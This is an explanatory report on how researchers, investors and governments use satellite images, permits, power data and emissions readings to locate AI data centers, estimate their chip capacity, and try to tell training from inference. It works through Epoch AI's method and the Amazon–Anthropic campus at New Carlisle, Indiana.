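# Telling frontier AI training clusters from inference and cloud data centers by outside observation

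## What outside observers are trying to tell apart

A data center is a building or group of buildings that holds computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies use data centers to store files, host websites and process payments, and in recent years also to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) on a very large scale. The biggest sites are hard to hide, but a photograph of the roof doesn't show whether the computers inside are creating a new AI model, answering questions from users of an existing one, or alternating between the two. Researchers, investors and governments try to work out which it is from evidence they can gather without going in. They are most concerned with sites where a developer may be creating its next leading model.

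### Training, inference and cloud computing

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of parameters, a very long list of numbers that a program combines with an input to compute an output. Training sets those numbers. A *training run* is the continuous computation that produces a model or substantially improves one, and for the leading models it takes many thousands of chips and usually months. A developer's *decisive training run* is the one it expects to produce its next leading model. The developer also does many smaller runs, most of them experiments. *Inference* is running a finished model to produce outputs, either for users or for the developer's own work.

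Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, even though it is part of a training run.

In general-purpose *cloud computing*, an operator such as Amazon Web Services rents processors, storage and software to many customers at once, who use them for whatever they like, such as hosting a shop's website or storing a hospital's records. A cloud data center can also run AI training or inference, because "cloud" describes a commercial arrangement rather than a kind of computation. For example, a cloud company can rent ten thousand AI chips to a developer, who then trains a model on them. The developer is then the *tenant*, the organization that uses the computing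 capacity, whether or not it owns the chips or the building. Observers want to distinguish AI computing from general-purpose cloud work.

That work runs mostly on general-purpose processors. Training and inference for large models both run on *accelerators*, chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs, which need far more electricity in a given space. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall with 72 GPUs, draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a common rack in a data center without AI draws about 10. Fans and air conditioners can cool a 10-kilowatt rack. At 100 kilowatts, operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through chillers or cooling towers, which a satellite can photograph.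 Power density and cooling therefore help observers distinguish AI from ordinary cloud work, but they do little to distinguish training from inference, since the same rack can do either.

A remote location is poor evidence that a data center is used for training, because a remote site with cheap power can also serve users well. Epoch AI calculates that a signal moving at 200,000 kilometers per second takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, and about four times as long to reach Tokyo. That delay is small compared with the ten seconds a model generating 100 words a second needs for a thousand-word answer. Driverless cars and AI-driven video games may be exceptions. Ordinary computing often benefits more from a central location on the network. Frankfurt had 126 data centers, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s Data Center Boom is Pushing the Power Grid to its Limits*,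 because it has a large internet exchange through which they can pass on data almost in real time.

Uptime requirements are less clear-cut. A chatbot's user or a cloud customer notices an outage within seconds. Nobody waits on a training run from minute to minute, and the developer can restart it from the last saved copy of the model, so a power cut only loses some work and leaves hardware idle for a while. A pure training site might therefore have less backup power, although the hardware is so expensive that operators have reason to keep it running whatever it is used for. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, backup capacity well below peak demand is increasingly common at the largest AI sites. This could be because the sites are used for training or because their operators have settled for a cheaper arrangement.

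### One step of a training run

Networking is where training differs most from the other uses. Large runs generally rely on *synchronous training*, in which all the accelerators compute, exchange results and start the next step together. In its simplest form, one step goes like this:

1. The training software divides a batch of examples among the workers. A worker is a machine, or a group of machines, that holds a full copy of the model.
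2. Each worker runs its copy on its own examples, measures the error in the outputs, and computes a gradient: one number per parameter, which gives the effect on the error of a small change in that parameter.
3. The workers exchange their gradients over the network and average them. Engineers call this operation an all-reduce.
4. Every worker applies the same averaged correction, so that all the copies are identical again, and the next step begins.

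With *N* workers, gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₙ (*n* = *N*) and a small step size *η*, each worker replaces its parameters *w* by *w* − *η*(*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ)/*N*. The average needs every term, so no worker can go on until the last gradient is in. The length of a step is roughly

*T* = max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) + *x*

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the workers' computing times and *x* is the time for the exchange (in practice the two overlap somewhat). If 9,999 workers finish in 1.0 second and one takes 1.2, then nearly the whole cluster stands idle for 0.2 seconds at every step. In *When Scaling Fails* (2026), a study of slowdowns in distributed training, this dependence on the slowest worker counts as a defining characteristic of large synchronous runs.

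The network can slow training as easily as a chip can. At two bytes per number, a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters has a two-terabyte gradient for every copy of the model at every step. A connection of one gigabit per second would take more than four hours to carry that gradient once, but only about 50 microseconds to carry a thousand-word answer, which is about six kilobytes of text. Delay matters as well as capacity. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), an account of Nvidia's networking hardware for training, reports that queues adding about 20 microseconds to the slowest messages are enough to hurt the gradient exchange significantly. Because the chips work in step, the power draw of thousands of them can also rise and fall together, and a meter may detect this.

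Inference also needs fast links, but over a shorter range. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators split them over several, which exchange intermediate results while they compute an answer. *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) explains that both training and inference use the all-reduce operation, so linked chips alone do not prove that a cluster is used for training. But groups of chips that serve different users do not need to exchange data with each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this difference in a proposal for inspectors. They would let a set of, for example, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict their connection to everything else, so that text could get out but gradients could not. The scheme requires physical access, and someone outside the building cannot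 see which chips the cables connect or what data they carry.

### Five questions

Talk of "finding" a training run tends to run several questions together:

1. Is this a data center?
2. Does it hold accelerators?
3. How many does it hold?
4. Are they training a model or serving one?
5. Is this the decisive training run, and whose is it?

Observers need separate evidence for each question about a data center. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used".

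An observer can tell from chillers, rows of generators and a substation that a large building is a data center and not a warehouse, but not that it holds AI accelerators. In December 2025 the imaging company SatVu released a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, that showed its cooling systems and substations. The operator was a bitcoin miner, according to Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025).

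Even when observers are certain that a site has accelerators, they may not know how many. Analysts often estimate the number from the site's power capacity, but their estimates of capacity differ. *Data Centers 2026*, a guide to the largest campuses from the newsletter Data Center Richness, cites an Amazon site that Epoch AI expects to be the first to reach one gigawatt and that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, ranks fourth. Sites also typically draw less power than their capacity, averaging 60 to 80 percent of it in Epoch AI's survey.

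Observers could count a site's chips exactly and still not know what the chips are doing. Epoch AI defines an AI data center by its specialized hardware and notes that such a site may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models. An operator can switch chips between these uses without changing anything a camera could record.

Proof that a cluster is used for training also does not show which job matters, if any does. The job records in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) come from a cluster used only for training, but several teams shared it, and several jobs could run at once, each on its own GPUs. Knowing who owns a site may not identify its user either. In its *Google Omaha* entry, for a site in Nebraska, Epoch AI estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing capacity of that many Nvidia H100 chips at peak 8-bit performance.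 The entry lists Google as the owner of the chips and "Google DeepMind (speculative)" as the user.

Uncertainty compounds when an analyst has to establish that a site is a data center, that it holds accelerators, that they are being used for training, and that the training run is decisive. If the analyst is 90 percent sure of each step given the ones before it, they should be about 66 percent sure of having found a decisive run. If the last two steps have even odds instead, the figure falls to 20 percent.

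### Three places to observe from

Most public work is *remote*, meaning that the observer touches neither the site nor its power supply. It relies mainly on satellite images, with photographs from aircraft and drones for closer views. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the resolution needed to identify a site's main features at 50 centimeters per pixel or better, and finds such images more useful for following construction than operation. They don't show chips, although a picture of an unfinished hall can sometimes reveal how many rows of racks the builder has planned. Heat images provide better evidence that equipment is running, but they don't show what it is computing. SatVu's HotSat-2, a heat-imaging satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details down to 3.5 meters.

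Documents fill some of the gaps. Developers of data centers with diesel generators normally need air-quality permits, which list the generators and their capacity and sometimes include blueprints or the owner's name. Utilities and grid operators publish figures on new loads and substations. Company statements are often the only public evidence of who uses a site and for what, so they can help answer the last two questions, but companies have reasons to make themselves look good. On April 21, 2025, Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared the announcement with images of the site, which showed unfinished foundations on April 3 and a frame only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its announcement was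 still a poor guide to the site's progress.

A second position is *at the grid connection*, where an observer measures the electricity that enters the site. The utility collects this information routinely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two ways a foreign government might get it, through espionage or by placing its own devices on the grid. The measurement combines the power used by chips, pumps, chillers and every tenant behind the connection, and it excludes any power the site generates for itself. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. *Power smoothing*, hardware or software that evens out the load a site places on the grid, can remove more detail from the measurement.

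The third position is *at a meter inside the fence*. The meter can cover the whole facility, as in the simulations of *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), or a single hall or rack, where it can measure the chips' power separately from the cooling's. Installing it usually takes the operator's consent, or a treaty that obliges the operator to consent. Baker and colleagues estimate that small margins of error may require a sensor for every AI chip, which means millions of devices, while one per rack would be cheaper but less exact. Results from this position do not carry over to the others, because second-by-second readings from a rack may reveal a training run that monthly photographs could not.

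### Who wants to know

Market researchers and investors mostly want to know how large a site is and when it will open. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* lists hedge funds and commodities analysts among the intended buyers of heat images, and Vantor (2026), a seller of satellite imagery, offers financial firms signs of construction progress before any formal announcement. Even a rough answer to the first three questions is useful to these customers.

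People who design AI treaties need to know more. Wasil and colleagues distinguish detecting unauthorized data centers from detecting unauthorized training runs, and expect that even on-site inspectors would probably need chips that log their activity to detect the runs. Treaty verifiers can negotiate for access, but a state deciding whether to deter or attack a rival's AI project probably cannot. That state also faces the hardest of the five questions, which is whether the rival's decisive run is happening at this site now. If it gets the answer wrong, it may threaten or destroy a data center that runs chatbots and stores hospital records while the training run continues elsewhere.

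## Epoch AI's satellite method: finding an AI data center and estimating its size

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, with an estimate of each one's power and computing capacity. It covers 96 sites, which have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of *IT power*, the power available to computing equipment, not counting cooling and other overhead. Its analysts work from satellite images, permits and company statements. They publish their formulas, so an outsider can check each step from a photograph of a roof to an estimate of the number of chips.

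### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually starts with leads from company announcements, news, social media and other databases, then uses satellite images to find the exact site. For example, its analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned the county in Google Earth until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land, where the buildings matched those of an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. A search sometimes turns up other data centers nearby. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, the analysts also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

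Satellite images are much less useful without a lead on where to look. The Federation of American Scientists, whose imagery guide covers much of the same material, considers them poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. The buildings can be too generic to pick out, and a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. The guide's author also annotated images for Epoch AI's database, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. A company leaves plenty of leads when it announces its sites, files for permits and hires thousands of builders, but a government building in secret would leave fewer.

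### Three signs of a data center

Once they have a candidate, Epoch AI's analysts look for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

1. *Cooling equipment outdoors.* It usually consists of rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
2. *Rows of backup generators.* These are mostly diesel machines in rectangular housings, lined up along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
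3. *A substation.* In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China it is often inside a building, with cables coming out.

The Federation of American Scientists' guide explains in more detail than Epoch AI how to avoid misidentifying buildings and equipment. Generators and chillers are both boxes in neat rows, but only chillers have fans. A big building with nothing but trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Transformers distinguish a substation from a switchyard, which reroutes power without changing its voltage. Even a correctly identified substation may belong to a factory next door. Most of the guide's patterns come from American sites, so an analyst should expect exceptions elsewhere. Amazon's standard buildings are an exception within the United States, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

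None of the three features is unique to AI data centers. The bitcoin mine at Rockdale has outdoor cooling and substations, and ordinary cloud data centers also have backup generators. A lot of cooling around a small building suggests the dense racks that AI chips need, but Epoch AI also looks for public evidence of who owns the chips. It mostly limits its coverage to sites that opened in 2024 or later, because those are more likely to be built for AI. To answer the second question, whether a data center holds accelerators, it therefore relies more on documents and opening dates than on satellite images.

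### What permits add

Operators have often sized their backup power to cover peak demand, so the total capacity of the generators listed in an air-quality permit gives a rough estimate of the whole site's peak power demand. Epoch AI checks this estimate against other evidence, since some sites have much less backup power than they would need at peak. Gas turbines need air permits too, and the applications can include blueprints, a street address and the number of buildings planned, so analysts can estimate a building's size before its foundations are poured.

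A permit shows what an operator is allowed to build and suggests what it intends to build, but images are better evidence of what it has installed. According to a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, permits covered 15 gas turbines at Colossus, a Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Plans can also be scaled back or delayed, and some local governments don't put their permits online.

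### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much computing equipment the builder expected to run. Epoch AI's analysts collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type and visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans. They use separate models for cooling towers, which evaporate water and have a few very large fans, and air-cooled chillers, which blow air over refrigerant coils and have many small fans. To count the small fans, they need images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel or better.

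They then apply two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Operators usually report it as an annual average. Epoch AI uses the ratio at full load, which tends to be a little higher because hot days need more cooling. Its default is 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. The 1.4 comes from averaging two published values, 1.44 and 1.35. The first formula includes a "cooling overhead" because power supplies and lights also give off heat that the cooling equipment has to remove. Cooling capacity should therefore be somewhere between IT power and total facility power.

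Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, gives a chance to check the model. An aerial image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this the model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit document for the site states the capacity in another form, as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

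144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than one percent. Epoch AI says it has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, including this one, and that the model's estimate was very close in both.

The close match only tests the step from fans to cooling capacity. The step from cooling capacity to IT power is less certain. At Omaha, if the peak PUE is 1.2, the cooling overhead should lie between 1 and 1.2, and 210.5 megawatts of cooling would suggest roughly 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's own database entry for the site gives each building 79 megawatts, less than half that. Spare towers might explain some of the difference, since operators have reason to install extra cooling to guard against overheating, and a spare tower looks the same from above as one in use.

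### From megawatts to chips

If a company has disclosed the number of chips at a site, the analysts can calculate IT power from the chips, which Epoch AI trusts more than the cooling model. They multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip and by 1.14, an allowance for network switches and other equipment outside the servers. Usually nobody has disclosed the number, and they have to go the other way:

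Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Here *server overhead* is the ratio of a server's total power to the power of its AI chips alone. Epoch AI puts it at 1.53 for a current type of Nvidia server. IT overhead is again 1.14. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the three factors multiply to 2.44, so about 41 percent of the electricity entering such a facility at full load reaches the AI chips.

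The last step converts chips of different kinds into a common unit, the H100-equivalent:

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100. This is half the speed Nvidia advertises, which assumes a shortcut called sparsity that most work can't use. For example, a hypothetical site might have 100 megawatts of IT power and chips that each draw 1,200 watts and run 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Each chip would account for 1,200 × 1.53 × 1.14, or about 2,090 watts of IT power, so the site would hold about 48,000 chips, or 120,000 H100-equivalents.

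The result depends heavily on the type of chip, which satellites can't see. Epoch AI infers it from who owns the chips and when the site opened, allowing three months between a chip's sale and its installation. For a Google site running in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of Google's TPU. Sometimes it also uses details of the buildings. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, one group of buildings had the same design as earlier ones but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI took this as a sign that they held the same number of servers, each using slightly more power. That fitted Nvidia's newer B300 chip, whose sales were rising at the time.

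Estimates of a building's computing capacity depend heavily on which chips it is thought to hold. In Omaha, Epoch AI assigns every building 79 megawatts of IT power, and the buildings might look much the same from above. But it estimates 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first building, which opened in 2024, and about 111,000 for the third, which opened around the end of June 2026. It projects about 401,000 for a fifth, expected in 2028. The choice of chip also affects the ranking of the world's largest sites. Epoch AI lists Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, has 946 megawatts but more computing capacity, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents against New Carlisle's 818,000.

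Epoch AI's method risks some circular reasoning. It uses its data on chip ownership to estimate what is in a data center, and it has used its analysis of xAI's data centers to estimate how many chips xAI owns. For this reason, Epoch AI says it relies only on the parts of the ownership data that are independent of its data center analysis.

### How far off the estimates can be

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. A photograph of the fans doesn't show how fast they are running. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. When it could compare the model's predictions with another figure, such as an estimate of IT power from a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

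This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysts tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors at first. A model usually fits the data it was tuned on better than new data. Epoch AI also gives a wider margin, which is safer to use. It expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 megawatts would usually mean a true value between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

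The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's figures for Colossus ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and finds this in line with the published capacity of 300 megawatts, although a range that wide would also fit many other capacities. The guide also describes a cruder check at the same site. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation about as big as one with a planned capacity of 150 megawatts, so it can probably supply about 150 megawatts too. This fits the local utility's announcement in May that it was building a substation to supply an additional 150 megawatts.

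Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error than using an imprecise model. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. That gave the analysts reason to doubt the estimate, but they might not have noticed the same mistake if it had given 400 megawatts for a 200-megawatt building.

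Analysts can also estimate size from floor area, which made the Fairwater figure look wrong. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses square footage to predict power capacity for sites that lack a capacity figure, and aerial images to check that each address belongs to a plausible building. Using floor area avoids confusing towers with condensers. But an AI rack can draw ten times as much power as an ordinary one, so floor area is a poor guide when the analyst doesn't know which kind a building holds.

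The best protection against error is to have several sources. Stargate Abilene is unusually well documented, and Epoch AI had six sources for it, some of them direct reports of power capacity and others outputs of its own models. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

### Whether a hall is running

A finished building may not be in use yet, so Epoch AI often has to infer when a hall started operating. It dates the opening of the first Omaha building to April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. That is a reasonable guess, but it would be wrong if chip deliveries were delayed, and satellite images would not show the delay.

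An ordinary photograph sometimes provides better evidence. A satellite can record the colors of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites such smears on many cooling fans, and cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings there were running. At Abilene, the analysts saw fewer cars beside two newer buildings than beside the first two and suspected that the newer ones were still starting up.

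Thermal cameras show more directly whether a data center is running, because they measure infrared light from warm surfaces and can distinguish a working chiller from an idle one. SynMax, which sells data on energy projects, describes an example in *Beyond the Visual*. It flew a thermal drone over a data center campus in Red Oak, Texas, and concluded that two 52-megawatt buildings were running, while two others were complete but idle. An industry database still listed one of the running buildings as under construction, with a start date more than five weeks away. SynMax charges $1,000 for such a flight and chose the example itself, but the result is specific enough for others to check.

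SatVu's claims about its satellites need more caution. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026) offers investors continuous monitoring in any weather that often detects a data center starting up days or weeks before the operator announces it. SatVu apparently had no working satellite at the time. Its first, HotSat-1, operated only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *New Announcement of Opportunity offers thermal infrared imaging from HotSat-1* (2024). The second did not launch until March 30, 2026. A month before that launch, a SatVu press release claimed that the company's image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine revealed near-real-time activity and showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. If SatVu's own satellite took the image, the image was about two years old by then. Weather is also a problem, because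 thick cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light.

HotSat-2 has since begun commercial operations, as SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported in June. At 3.5 meters per pixel, a cooling tower with two 5.5-meter fans would be about three pixels long. An analyst could probably distinguish a warm bank of cooling units from a cold one but could not inspect each fan. The free alternative, the US government's Landsat satellite program, is much coarser. It provides thermal data at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study of heat in cities. One Landsat pixel covers as much ground as about 800 HotSat-2 pixels.

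According to ESA, HotSat-1 can detect temperature differences of about 2°C and revisits a site every one to two days. That revisit time is short enough to date the opening of a data hall to within a few days if skies are clear, but far too long to follow the second-by-second power swings of a training run. SatVu says the rapid revisits needed for fast-changing sites will come from a fleet of eight satellites, most of which it has yet to launch.

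If a site generates its own power, exhaust gases are another sign that it has started up. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2. They used hourly readings from TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that measures air pollution over North America. The exhaust is hard to pick out in a single reading, so they rotated the readings to line up the wind directions, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the pollution pattern from before the turbines arrived. A plume first appeared in December 2025. It grew more slowly than the number of turbines on site, which suggests that the operator was running only some of them.

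After February 2026 the emissions averaged about 870 kilograms an hour. Gauld and colleagues estimate that this was roughly 19 times what they would expect under the permit, which covers 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls. The company was still relying on temporary turbines, and in late July only 14 of the 69 turbines on site had those controls. Emissions at the expected level would have been too faint to detect, so the method works only for plants that pollute heavily and would miss a grid-powered data center.

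### How much the survey covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. In an estimate dated December 3, 2026, Epoch AI now puts its coverage at 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate both the capacity of the sites it knows and the world total, which it gets from its estimates of chip sales.

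On the central estimate, more than half of the world's AI computing capacity is outside Epoch AI's survey. Some of it is in older data centers, which Epoch AI mostly leaves out, and some is in the many sites below 100 megawatts. Knowing who bought the chips helps only a little in locating them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses earlier Epoch AI data, from when the survey covered 15 percent of the total, and calculates that analysts could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. The analysts did not know which buildings held most of those chips.

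Small sites may also be undetectable from above. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts. This is because cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller data centers use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this was a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest known sites have a hundred times that. The limit therefore matters more for hidden or scattered capacity than for the biggest campuses.

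### Which of the five questions the method answers

Epoch AI's method reliably shows whether a large site that has attracted some public notice is a data center. With help from documents, it can usually also support a judgement that the site holds accelerators. The estimated number of accelerators depends on an uncertain figure for IT power and a guess about the chips. In late 2024, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number and type of chips and the power consumption are difficult to extract from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images still support broad estimates of capacity. Both seem right, since Epoch AI gets its chip figures by combining satellite images with sales data and company statements.

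The method does not address whether the accelerators are training a model or serving one, and Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center covers both. Epoch AI generally groups buildings less than 10 kilometers apart into one data center if they have a common operator or hardware owner, whether or not a network connects them. A site with a million H100-equivalents may therefore not be a single cluster capable of one synchronous training run. Epoch AI bases H100-equivalents on 8-bit performance because it believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, but it applies the same measure to every site, so a high figure is not evidence of training.

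Epoch AI's database gives some indication of whose training run a site might host. It names an AI developer as the user at 71 of the 96 sites and marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. Developers often keep their rental deals with cloud companies secret, so some of these names are guesses. Even where Epoch AI is confident of the user, as it is of OpenAI at Stargate Abilene, the entry does not show what the user runs there.

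## Amazon and Anthropic at New Carlisle: a frontier cluster in ordinary cloud buildings

The data center that Amazon built on farmland at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any in Epoch AI's survey. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it. The site is the largest known part of Project Rainier, in which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, supplies Anthropic with computing capacity from several sites. The buildings resemble those AWS uses for ordinary cloud computing, and outside air cools them, so an analyst looking for chillers and cooling towers would probably overlook the site.

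### How the campus grew

According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, workers began clearing land in the north of the site in February 2024 and in the south that June. The first seven buildings were probably running by the following summer. Epoch AI dates each stage from satellite images and how long earlier buildings took.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Reason for the date |
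|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 23, 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 | All roofs complete for more than five months |
| December 23, 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 | Roofs complete for over seven months; generators and roof chimneys look finished |
| March 23, 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 | Time that earlier buildings took from a similar state |
| October 19, 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Five months after the roofs, plus four for unfinished equipment |
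| March 2028 (projected) | 1–32 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 | Time that buildings 1–16 took from a similar state |

The analysts estimate that each of the first 16 buildings uses about 57 megawatts. They probably worked from generator capacity, since their sources include an air permit application for the northern part of the campus and the backup generator it refers to. They could not get the power figures by counting fans.

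To get from power to computing capacity, they need to know the chips, which are mostly Trainium2s, accelerators that Amazon designs itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates 871 watts of IT power per Trainium2. It gives the chip's peak 8-bit speed as 1,299 trillion operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for an H100. For the first seven buildings:

398 megawatts ÷ 871 watts ≈ 457,000 chips

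457,000 × 1,299 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 300,000 H100-equivalents

Buildings 17 and 18 get about 1,040 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 754 in the older buildings. The higher figure nearly matches the 2028 projection, which is based on Amazon's newer Trainium3 chips. Epoch AI therefore seems to assume Trainium3 in these two buildings, although its site summary mentions only Trainium2.

The October 2026 total relies partly on an earlier forecast, since the latest image listed for the site is from June 3, when buildings 17 and 18 had roofs but unfinished generators and cooling. If those two buildings are late, the campus has 910 megawatts of IT power, less than Colossus 2's 946. Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers* puts New Carlisle past one gigawatt around the spring of 2026, half a year earlier than Epoch AI does. The two accounts are consistent if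 Cleanview means total facility power, since 910 megawatts times Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.2 is about 1,090 megawatts.

Epoch AI bases its 2028 projection on a May 2026 permit that suggests 2.3 gigawatts of total facility power. Dividing that by 1.2 gives almost exactly the projected IT power. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* gives a similar plan of 30 buildings and up to 2.2 gigawatts. The completion date is less certain because Epoch AI counts 22 months from May 2026, when it says the foundations of several new buildings were visible, but its note for June 3 describes the same land as bare.

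### Why the cooling test fails

When Epoch AI launched its database, it said cooling infrastructure was a key feature that makes large data centers discoverable. Little of it is visible at New Carlisle. Amazon says its data centers in St. Joseph County, which includes the campus, use no cooling water from October to March and need it for only a few hours on an average day in the other months. Epoch AI lists the campus's cooling type as "unknown", and its cooling model doesn't cover standard AWS buildings.

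The chips help explain how Amazon can run a frontier cluster in ordinary cloud buildings. A Trainium2 accounts for 871 watts of IT power, while Epoch AI puts Nvidia's GB200 at 2,090. Amazon needs more Trainium2 chips for the same computing capacity, but each gives off less heat, and Amazon can spread them over more space. Each of the first seven buildings holds about 65,000 Trainium2 chips, by Epoch AI's figures.

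An analyst with only images could still identify New Carlisle as a data center from its generators and substation, and probably as Amazon's from its resemblance to the company's other buildings. But that resemblance could also lead the analyst to mistake it for an ordinary cloud campus. Its size might raise suspicion, though Amazon's very large cloud business also needs a lot of space. A survey that counted only sites with outdoor cooling equipment would miss this campus, which has about 7 percent of the IT power in Epoch AI's database, and might miss other Amazon sites of the same design.

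Epoch AI replies that it expects this design to become "less and less viable" as power densities rise. New Carlisle itself shows some sign of this. Epoch AI's notes mention unfinished cooling units next to buildings 17 and 18, which have about 64 megawatts each, more than the older buildings, and probably newer chips. But the notes don't identify the units, and the same entry says the campus doesn't use external cooling.

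However, Amazon still plans to cool at least one new campus mainly with air, using water for about 2 percent of the year. Butler (2026) reports in *Amazon AWS Breaks Ground On $7BN Data Center In Indiana* that Amazon broke ground on the $7 billion campus in November 2026 at Wheatfield, also in Indiana. The campus may have up to nine buildings and will take several years to build. This is only weak evidence against Epoch AI's forecast, because Butler doesn't mention AI chips, and "air cooling" could mean air-cooled chillers, which a satellite can see.

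Even if the forecast is right, it applies to future buildings. The first 16 at New Carlisle already hold 686,000 H100-equivalents, and denser chips elsewhere won't make those buildings easier to recognize. An operator that wanted to avoid attention could also keep its racks less dense and pay for more floor space.

### What settled the matter

The permits showed how much power the campus had, but a permit for diesel generators doesn't identify the computers they back up. The evidence for the chips came from an interview with Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, quoted in Epoch AI's entry for October 17, 2025. He said that "about 500,000" Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. Later that month, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported nearly 500,000 chips in seven buildings. Epoch AI also judged from the roofs that seven buildings were running.

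The calculated 457,000 chips also fit Garman's statement. This is limited support, because Epoch AI took the figure of 871 watts per chip from its own data center research, which may have drawn on this campus.

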